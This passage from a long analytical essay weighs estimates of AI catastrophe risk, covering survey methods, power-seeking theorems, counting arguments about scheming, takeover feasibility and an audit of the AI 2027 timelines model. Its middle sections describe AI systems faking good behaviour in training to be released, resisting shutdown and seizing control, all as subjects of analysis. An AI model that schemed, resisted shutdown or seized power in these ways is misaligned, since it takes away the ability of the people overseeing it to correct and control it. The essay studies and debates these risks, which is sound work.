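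The pooling argument does not fit these results well. No single respondent made any of the 5,000 complete forecasts, and the essay treats them as worlds we might live in, for which the ordinary mean is correct. The house example gives a good reason to publish a distribution, and most of the critics agreed with it, but it does not justify lowering the probability.

The survey also may not support a division into safe and dangerous worlds, because the spread in the results measures disagreement between people. If all 42 people had answered 50% to a question, the simulation would have shown no spread for that premise, even if each of them believed that alignment would turn out to be either very easy or nearly impossible. The spread might match the real division between easy and hard worlds, but the method doesn't ensure this.

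### Correlated premises

The simulation also mixes answers from different respondents in a single run. In another reader's example, Aida gives 10% for each of the six premises and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the mean of their views is 47%. Drawing each answer at random from Aida or Bjorn gives a mean of 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one of Aida's answers.

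The effect in the real survey was smaller but still large. When Bates kept each person's six answers together, the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when the inputs were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. That is reasonable for a rough picture of the distribution, but the error matters more for the fund's decision. The ordinary mean of 17.3% is slightly higher than the fund's starting estimate of 15%, so it gives the fund no reason to lower that estimate.

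Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why they are correlated. Mixing answers across people might remove an error if some people are gloomy and their mood affects every answer. But if people give high answers throughout because they expect AI systems to be extremely capable, the correlation reflects a belief about how the premises are connected, and mixing loses that information.

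Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated inputs. Inputs could be correlated if, for example, the first AGI were a simulated human brain, because its arrival date and the ease of aligning it would both depend on progress in brain simulation. Bates found more correlation in the survey than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about alignment, and thought fixing the method would take a better statistician.

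The same issue arises when people describe safety as a series of protective layers, all of which must fail before disaster happens, because one cause can make several layers fail together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises these "linear" models. He argues that, because of the relationships between the layers, someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another should give doom a higher probability than first seems right.

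### A model with adjustable assumptions

Martin, Chrisman and Englander built a version of Carlsmith's chain that runs in a web browser. Users set the six probabilities with sliders, or load the estimates of any of Carlsmith's reviewers. They can also weigh the chain against broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, or the way more intelligent species have displaced less intelligent ones. Someone who distrusts long chains of reasoning can give the chain less weight without disputing any single premise.

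The model also has a setting for how uncertain the six inputs are. Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, Martin, Chrisman and Englander increased the uncertainty about all six inputs together. The median risk fell to about 0.75%, but the mean dropped only very slightly, and only because they had kept the median of each input fixed instead of its mean.

In the reverse framing, catastrophe happens unless people solve six separate problems, and greater uncertainty raises the median risk. Being less sure about the inputs can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so neither this rise nor the fall under the original framing is evidence about the actual risk.

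This also explains why Bates's method worked in the field he borrowed it from. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used it to study why nobody has detected alien civilisations. They asked how likely it was that there are none nearby. The answer depends on the low end of the distribution for the number of civilisations, and greater uncertainty makes very low numbers more likely. The overall probability of an AI catastrophe is instead the mean of its distribution, and greater uncertainty has no such effect on the mean.

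Users can change the values in the model, but it treats the six inputs as independent, so they can't test the assumption that most undermined Bates's result. They also have to use Carlsmith's steps, so changing the values can't settle a disagreement about which steps belong in the model. At a later workshop on the model, participants pointed out that some takeovers would skip the step of causing a trillion dollars of damage, for instance if people gradually handed power to a system that gained its resources legally. They also thought the chain of steps was biased towards optimism, but they did not want to replace it with one biased towards pessimism.

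### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to include such doubts in the number. A calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The argument might rest on a false theory, model the problem badly, or contain a mistake in the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

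P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the published estimate multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the probability the reader would give to the catastrophe if the argument were unsound, multiplied by the chance that it is unsound.

Suppose one writer argues for a 0.01% risk of AI catastrophe and another for 99%. A reader thinks each argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it were not (all invented numbers). The results are:

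- Low estimate: 0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020, or 2%.
- High estimate: 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.812, or 81%.

The low estimate becomes 200 times larger. The high one falls by less than a fifth, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 1% to 19%. With these numbers, even an argument that the risk is zero would leave the reader at 2%, and one that catastrophe is certain would leave the reader at 82%. Each estimate moves towards the 10% that the reader would fall back on, not towards 50%, so an estimate of 5% would rise only to 6%.

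Ord and colleagues tested the idea on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator for which scientists had calculated very low risks of disaster. Suppose a safety argument gives a risk of one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in a thousand if this argument were flawed. The total risk is then about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw. In the 2010 *Journal of Risk Research* version, Ord and colleagues concluded that the collider's risks were larger than the official estimates.

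The formula is a good test of extreme estimates. For example, Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's premises multiply to 0.00002%. A reader who would put the risk at 1% if Thorstad's reasoning failed could accept that figure only if they gave the reasoning less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing. Few arguments about the future of a technology deserve that much trust. Similarly, a reader who would put the risk at 10% if the argument for a 99% estimate failed could accept that estimate only if they gave the argument not much more than a 1% chance of failing.

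The correction is much harder to apply to moderate estimates, because nobody can calculate the fallback probability. It has to be what the reader would believe about AI without the argument in question, and two people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about that as well. Applying the correction can also count the same doubt twice, because someone who says 5% after considering everything, including the chance of being wrong, has already made it.

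### Models borrowed from engineering

Some researchers are adapting the methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts with a specific scenario, such as one type of criminal attacking one type of target. It breaks the yearly damage into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack.

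They first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would change each one. The experts give a most likely value and a range, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines their answers. In an invented example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected annual loss is $20 million. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected loss rises to $80 million.

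Events can prove a result like this wrong within a few years, which is a major advantage over p(doom). Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when the yearly figures show no increase. A regulator could also compare the result with a limit set in advance. American aviation rules, for example, require that the worst failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The researchers intend the method to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control too, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

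*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list what this approach still lacks. One problem is that most current models assume their inputs are independent, though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Without that assumption, experts would have to estimate the strength of any correlation between each pair of inputs. Five inputs make ten pairs, Carlsmith's six premises make 15, and ten inputs make 45. The estimates might be so uncertain that they made the model worse.

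A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, can represent some of these connections, but the number of probabilities it needs can grow exponentially with the number of causes. An event with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations, and each may need its own estimate. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods after an attack and attackers adapting in turn. Most models describe a single moment, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that the field has the resources to keep updating them as AI improves.

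Another open problem is coverage, since a set of scenarios leaves out whatever nobody chose to model. The total may therefore be only a lower bound. A lower bound is acceptable for finding the weakest point in an attack, but not for showing that a system is safe. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because when data are scarce it can make a result look precise even though small changes in the assumptions still change it a lot.

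The hardest problem is validation, because there are no past catastrophes to compare the models with. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by giving novice hackers access to an AI system and comparing their improvement with the figure in the model. They also recommend checking whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. A stable ranking shows that the model is consistent, but the model could still be wrong.

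Several models can be more useful than one. Two models might disagree about the yearly damage from attacks but agree on which defence would reduce it most, and a government choosing between defences may need only the ranking. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the models share an assumption. Ten models that all treat the steps of an attack as independent could produce similar answers that are all too low.

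## Testing the theoretical premises behind the numbers

Nobody has data on superintelligent systems, so much of the gap between Carlsmith's 40% and Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty comes from theoretical disagreements, especially over whether such systems would seek power. Critics can test theoretical claims without estimating probabilities, for example by checking whether a word changes meaning partway through an argument, or by applying the same reasoning to a case where the answer is already known.

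A useful map of the weak steps comes from Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Grace divides the usual case into three claims:

1. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future from humans.

Grace then lists gaps in the reasoning for each claim, and warns that some of them can probably be filled. Readers can also use the map to see which claims an objection affects. Refuting one argument for the third claim does not affect the first two, and may not refute the third, because Grace supports it with both a fast and a slow scenario.

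### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon ask whether the standard argument for existential risk from AI is valid, meaning whether its conclusion would follow if its premises were true. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant system might have making paper clips as its only goal.

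Müller and Cannon argue that the two premises of the argument for existential risk from AI use "intelligence" in different senses. One premise, that AI could surpass people at everything and escape their control, requires general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The other, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. The conclusion doesn't follow unless "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises, and they think at least one premise is false if it does.

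The obvious reply is to use the instrumental sense throughout and say that a system skilled enough at reaching its goals could take control without questioning them. The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the standard argument against Müller and Cannon differently, arguing that a system could reflect on its goals and still keep them. People often understand the case for vegetarianism and still eat meat.

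Carlsmith's chain of premises mostly avoids the charge, because it defines its systems by a list of abilities and keeps that definition throughout. The remaining questions are factual. Could a system be excellent at science, strategy and hacking without reconsidering its goals? If it did reconsider them, would it end up with better ones? I don't think analyzing the word "intelligence" can answer either question.

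Müller and Cannon allow that they may have made a mistake, or that some other argument for existential risk may be sound. An invalid argument can have a true conclusion, so a reader who agrees that the standard argument is invalid should return to the probability they would have given without it, which need not be low. To lower that probability further, a critic would have to describe a plausible world in which AI becomes superintelligent, its goals could be anything, and people are still safe.

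### Whether self-improvement accelerates

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore start an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine builds a better one. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) examines the strong form of this claim, in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

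That requires extremely fast growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same growth takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad's starting point is that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. This sets a low initial probability and isn't itself evidence about AI, but Thorstad adds four reasons that are:

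- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s it was less than one.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine tenths of a program's running time can shrink to nothing but the last tenth can't shrink at all, the program becomes only ten times faster.
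- Hardware runs into physical limits, such as overheating and the size of atoms, and chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Performance grows more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

The last reason depends on the scale of measurement. Chess and Go players measure skill in Elo points, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady gain in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to supply a metric that does grow exponentially, and the evaluation group METR published a candidate in 2025. It rates a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the hardest software tasks the model can manage. For the best models,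 that time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, so whether progress looks linear or exponential depends as much on the scale as on the systems being measured.

Thorstad is more persuasive on what past growth can prove. In 1960, researchers fitted an accelerating curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but the population is now only a little over eight billion. The philosopher David Chalmers, defending the idea of an intelligence explosion, argued that a more intelligent designer will build proportionally more intelligent systems. He gave the example of Alan Turing, whose small advantage over an average person enabled him to design a computer when the average person could not. As Thorstad replies, this is one observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also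 equates intelligence with skill at designing computers, though many people as intelligent as Turing lacked that skill.

A simple equation from Bostrom shows what the two sides disagree about:

dI/dt = O / R

In this model, the rate at which intelligence (I) grows equals optimization power (O), the effort going into improvement, divided by recalcitrance (R), the system's resistance to being improved. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) works through two cases. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion.

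Many other cases are possible. Suppose effort grows as I^a and recalcitrance as I^b, where I is intelligence, so that dI/dt = I^(a − b). Suppose also that intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 a year.

| *a* − *b* | Time for intelligence to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 years (and infinite at 2 years) |
| 1 | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 | 61 years |
| 0 | 999 years |

Benthall's exponential case is the row for 1, and the straight line is the row for 0. The top row could describe a world in which improvement keeps getting harder (*b* = 0.5) but effort grows even faster (*a* = 2), perhaps because smarter systems also earn the money to run more copies of themselves. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find supports a value of *b* above zero, but it rules out none of the rows because it gives no value for *a*. It also can't show that the exponents would stay the same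 over a thousandfold increase, which an explosion would need.

Benthall tried to establish the recalcitrance of one ability, prediction, from first principles. The model is an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. Such a reasoner can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better initial beliefs, P(H), but has no intelligent way to choose them except by learning from data. Or it can get better data by interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve much by rewriting its own code, and that the important questions are about access to hardware and data.

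This is a good argument against a program that becomes superintelligent overnight on a single isolated computer. It is much weaker against a system that can rent more computers and run experiments. Knowing that a limit exists also doesn't tell us how far below it today's systems are. No chess program can play better than perfectly, but programs went far beyond the best humans. Benthall's abstract rejects the possibility of the disaster, but the model supports only the weaker statement, made twice in the body of the paper, that the argument isn't decisive.

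Evidence on AI's contribution to AI research began to appear in 2025, and it partly supports both sides. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, made one component of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so this was a real but small case of AI improving AI. However, the change cut total training time by only 1%. This implies that the component took up about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. This is a small example of Thorstad's bottleneck, although a system that can improve one component can go on to improve others.

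Also in 2025, METR ran a randomised experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved too much since then for the 19% to indicate their effect today, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust a lab's impression of its own speed. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of that speed, because a lab could hand over nearly all its programming and still progress at the old pace if its researchers spend their time waiting for chips or experimental results. To estimate *a* − *b*, someone would have to measure how much faster research goes as the models improve, while holding computing power and staff constant.

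The evidence so far doesn't settle the growth dispute, which matters more to some estimates than to others. A forecast of extinction within ten years is harder to support without an intelligence explosion, because an explosion is one of the main ways extinction could happen that soon. Carlsmith's argument has no premise about an explosion and runs to 2070, so a reader could accept everything in Thorstad's article and still think that ordinary progress will produce dangerous systems by then.

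### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Many inputs depend on the claim that an AI system with almost any goal would seek power, because power helps achieve almost any goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, a reward function scores outcomes, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible score.

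In a small invented case, an AI system can let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different scores can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest score in six of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the optimal policy is to stay on, although nobody rewarded the system for surviving. If staying on let the system choose among 99 outcomes, the share would be 99%.

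Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for a broad class of environments. They define the power of a position, roughly, as how well an optimal agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. If one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, in a precise sense involving symmetries of the environment, then keeping the larger set of options is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's scores among the outcomes in every possible way, keeping the larger set is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions.

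The proof is correct but easy to overinterpret. "Power" here includes keeping options open in ways that harm nobody, and the small example contains no people to overpower. The 75% is a share of reward functions, not the probability that a company will build a system that resists being shut down. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, and they can deliberately pick a case, among the six, where obeying a shutdown command gets the top score.

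Critics also object that trained systems need not resemble optimal policies. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its behaviour scores well, but this doesn't ensure that the network works out which outcome scores highest and pursues it. Turner came to share this concern, and argued in 2022 that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming the network's goal.

In a follow-up paper that year, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved similar results for many decision-makers that aren't optimal, as long as changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. This answers much of the objection about optimality, but not the one about random choice, because the result still concerns most settings, and training doesn't pick a setting at random.

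Grace's first group of gaps concerns whether the theorems apply to real products. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and a thermostat has a little. A much more goal-directed system might upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. In between, Grace imagines a household robot made from a huge number of if-then rules. It reliably tidies up but has no rule that would lead it to look for new ways to get a tidy house.

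Buyers might prefer something like that robot. If the relentless pursuit of goals tends to go wrong, customers will run into small failures before it destroys anything. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace concedes that the market would still produce more goal-directed systems than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Companies have since worked hard on AI agents that carry out long tasks, so demand extends beyond simple tools. But an agent that finishes a week's work could still be much less goal-directed than one that would acquire resources forever.

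An AI system's incentive to seek power also depends on how far into the future its goals extend. Someone who only wants to win their current timed chess game has no reason to invest money for better chess lessons. Similarly, an AI system whose goals end with the current task gains little from taking over the world. Grace thinks commercial demand for goals that extend over centuries may be small, but acknowledges that training for short-term goals might still produce long-term ones.

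### Counting possible goals

Even if AI systems pursue goals, those goals might be good. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a bad goal, because far more possible goals would be bad for humans than good. A more specific version concerns scheming, in which a system behaves well during training only so that people will release it. A system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to do this, so good behaviour in training is compatible with many bad goals and only a few good ones. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% under certain conditions, partly because of a cautious version of this argument.

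In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize counting arguments by applying the same reasoning to a question with a known answer. Suppose a network learns to label photographs as cats or dogs from ten examples, then labels ten new ones. The new photographs can be labeled in 1,024 ways, all compatible with perfect answers on the first ten, but only 11 of those ways get at least nine of the new photographs right. Counting possibilities would therefore give the network about a 1% chance of doing that well, and would make success practically impossible on larger sets. Yet trained networks routinely label new photographs correctly. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting is an unreliable guide to what training produces.

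Hubinger, whose extinction estimate caused the quarrel of September 2026, replied in 2024 that his critics had counted the wrong things. Training searches through settings of a network's weights, and many settings can produce the same labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million settings label all ten new photographs correctly because they use a simple rule about ears and snouts, while each of the other 1,023 possible labellings has only 100 settings. A setting chosen at random would then label every photograph correctly about 91% of the time. Counting settings gives a sensible answer here because it gives more weight to simple rules, which real networks also tend to favour.

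I think this reply successfully defends counting as a method, but not as a source of numbers. To apply it to goals, we would need to know how many settings produce a system that sincerely tries to help, and how many produce one that pretends to. The count favours safety if helping is the simpler rule, and scheming if "pursue this goal and behave well while people are watching" is simpler or if many more goals fit that description. Nobody knows how to do this count for a large model. Belrose and Pope's title still goes a little too far, because anyone who had assumed that only good goals can produce good behaviour in training should become less confident on learning that other goals would produce it too.

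Grace reaches a similar conclusion by asking how closely an AI system's goals must match human values. People's values differ, and most people don't regard a future run by other humans as equivalent to extinction, so Grace argues that the system's goals needn't match anyone's exactly. An older argument holds that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as a dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many real faces almost never do.

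The comparison with generated faces is a good argument against the idea that training will miss some obvious part of human values. It is weaker against scheming, because anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose, but people can judge a system's goals only by its behaviour, which would look fine if the system were scheming. Grace partly recognises this by setting aside systems that only pretend to have the intended goals.

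### Whether killing everyone is feasible

The claims so far concern what an AI system would try to do, but a forecast of extinction also assumes that it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, led a small team that studied only whether it could. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer gives the team's hypothesis, which a single convincing counterexample would refute: nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

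The team looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that even launching all of the world's nuclear warheads, about 12,000, would probably leave survivors. They considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They thought it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction.

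The arithmetic about survivors is a useful reminder that a very large disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. It is less useful as a forecast, because survivors would also need food and one another, and a hostile AI system might try again. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, published by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, makes two larger objections. The first is that nothing would limit an advanced AI system to the three methods that the team studied. The second is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of its nine million people, or about 0.01%. An AI system that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

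The Dutch example exaggerates how easy this would be, because a German army had already invaded and the bombing only completed the defeat. But the general point is right, and it shows which numbers the RAND study can affect. A proof that AI could never kill everyone would refute Hubinger's figure but barely affect Carlsmith's, which requires only that people lose power permanently. Benthall quotes Geoffrey Hinton's advice, from a BBC interview, to ask a chicken what it is like not to be the apex intelligence. Chickens also illustrate the difference between the two figures, because they have no power over their future but are far from extinct.

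*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) focuses on speed. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible but thinks these writers treat the world like a chessboard, where the stronger player will win and nobody needs to know how. In the physical world, Kaveh argues, moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and somebody may notice the preparations for a worldwide attack.

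A much stronger chess player can lose after starting without a queen, and Grace similarly argues that a lack of other resources can outweigh an advantage in intelligence. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. Humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate knowledge, so a genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch water. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on the staff. We therefore shouldn't expect a single system slightly more intelligent than a person to outdo a whole society. A large population of AI systems might, and Grace's best guess is that AI would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating.

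Kaveh's argument most weakens estimates with short deadlines. If building factories and moving materials takes decades, extinction by 2030 becomes much less likely, but the same delay hardly lowers the risk from an AI system that already has control and can wait. The "probably ever" in the title therefore needs a separate argument that physical obstacles would also stop AI from gaining control, or that people would take control back.

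Critics can reply to both Vermeer and Kaveh that failing to find a route doesn't prove there is none, but the failure is still evidence, and it is stronger the more likely the search was to succeed if a route existed. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a feasible route exists, and that a team would have a 50% chance of finding it if it did. If the team finds nothing, the reader's estimate should fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If the team had only a 10% chance of finding the route, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. People who expect superintelligence to invent methods that no human would think of will put the team's chance close to zero and barely change their minds. Since almost no evidence of this kind could count against their view, they should give some other reason to think that such methods exist.

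### What a correct theorem settles

Anyone who accepts the assumptions of a correct proof has to accept its conclusion. After Turner's result, nobody can reasonably say that an optimal agent would seek power only if someone had given it a desire for power. In the small example, 18 of the 24 reward functions favour staying on, regardless of any further argument about AI.

A computer can check such a proof line by line, but people need evidence and judgement to decide whether a commercial AI model behaves like an optimal policy, or whether its developers' choice of reward resembles a random one. Thorstad's 0.1% and Carlsmith's 40% are both compatible with every theorem about power-seeking. To choose between them, a reader has to decide how closely the systems that companies train will resemble the ones in the proofs.

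## Rebuilding a forecast from its code: the AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over programming early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. The group also published the model behind the dates, including its code, so critics could run the model as well as dispute its premises.

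The model forecasts when AI will reach a certain level of ability. It doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe, but every risk estimate with a deadline depends on a forecast like this. In the invented 6% estimate of AI doom by 2040, for example, halving the chance that superintelligence arrived by then halved the estimate. Early arrival may also make superintelligence more likely to cause a catastrophe, because it leaves less time to prepare. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that companies are not on track to align an AI system able to replace their own researchers in 2027, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it.

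The model forecasts the arrival of an AI programmer, not of superintelligence. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland explained that progress might become very fast once AI automates AI research, so the date of automation matters most. A separate forecast covers the later steps. If humans alone would need three years for the next step and AI makes research five times faster, that step takes about seven months. The audit described here covers only the forecast for the AI programmer.

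### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define an AI as a superhuman coder if a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies of it for every research engineer, with each copy doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The time-horizon method extends METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured in human working time. In early 2025 the best public model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, while Jurkovic's was about six weeks. At 2,000 working hours a year, those targets are about 16 and 10 doublings away. At their central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, reaching Lifland's target would take just over six years and reaching Jurkovic's a little under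 four.

Lifland and Jurkovic nevertheless both got a median of 2027 from this method, for two reasons. First, Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would keep taking the same time, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were similar. Second, the model speeds up progress on all three curves because better AI helps people do AI research, so even the "exponential" curve grows faster than an exponential.

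The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and estimates when AI will match the best humans on it. It then adds time for abilities the benchmark doesn't test. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland allowed 18 months for progressing to month-long projects, three for handling large codebases and six for working without ready-made tests. He added another 15.5 months for smaller gaps, cost and speed, and unknown obstacles. Lifland preferred this method, and his inputs gave a median of December 2028. Jurkovic's gave 2027, and those of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2032.

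The year 2027 was never the whole team's central estimate. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story for general readers, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The story kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

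### A curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date

The most disputed part of the model is the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and so on. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. In general, if the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter by a fraction *a*, the horizon after *t* months is

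H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a)).

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when *a* is 10%, so the horizon grows without limit as *t* approaches T/*a* and the bracket approaches zero. The starting horizon, H₀, only multiplies the result, so it doesn't affect when this happens. With the model's value of 4.5 months for T, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, before counting any speed-up from AI research.

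Starting from 15 minutes, the two main curves diverge like this:

| Months from start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year the curves differ by only about 20%, too little for a few noisy measurements to tell them apart. By the third year they imply very different outcomes.

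The target also matters much less if each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland's target of ten years is 80 times Jurkovic's six weeks. The longer target adds 28 months if doublings take constant time, but only about eight if they shrink. A Reddit user tried an extreme case, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The full model still put the most likely date for a superhuman coder in mid-2026, with a median of 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant pace but delay Jurkovic's target by only 15 months with shrinking doubling times.

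AI's time horizon could eventually become infinite. On AXRP, Lifland argued that AI will at some point beat the best humans at tasks of every length. A plain exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential. Lifland also thinks that someone who can complete a 100-year project has nearly all the skills needed for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many new things. These are decent reasons to expect some acceleration, but they are also consistent with other curves and don't establish when the acceleration starts.

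The size of the reduction, 10%, had even less support. Lifland recalled choosing it because it "seems roughly reasonable". Before the other adjustments, a 10% reduction puts Lifland's ten-year target 37 months away, compared with 51 months at 5% and 22 months at 20%.

### What titotal found in the code

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the audit in June 2025. The model's write-up contained almost no equations, so titotal derived them from about 300 lines of code, then plotted the curves implied by each forecaster's central values.

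The model drew most of its inputs at random from wide ranges, but it fixed two of them. Every simulation started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements are uncertain, and every curve with shrinking doubling times made each doubling exactly 10% shorter than the last. The final spread of dates therefore seemed to reflect all the uncertainty, but it omitted the uncertainty in one of the most influential inputs.

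titotal also ran the model backwards. If its account of how AI speeds up research is right, it should describe the recent past as well as the future. Run back to 2022 with Jurkovic's values, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than three years earlier. Jurkovic's own estimate, elsewhere in the same document, was that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made progress in algorithms only 3% to 30% faster.

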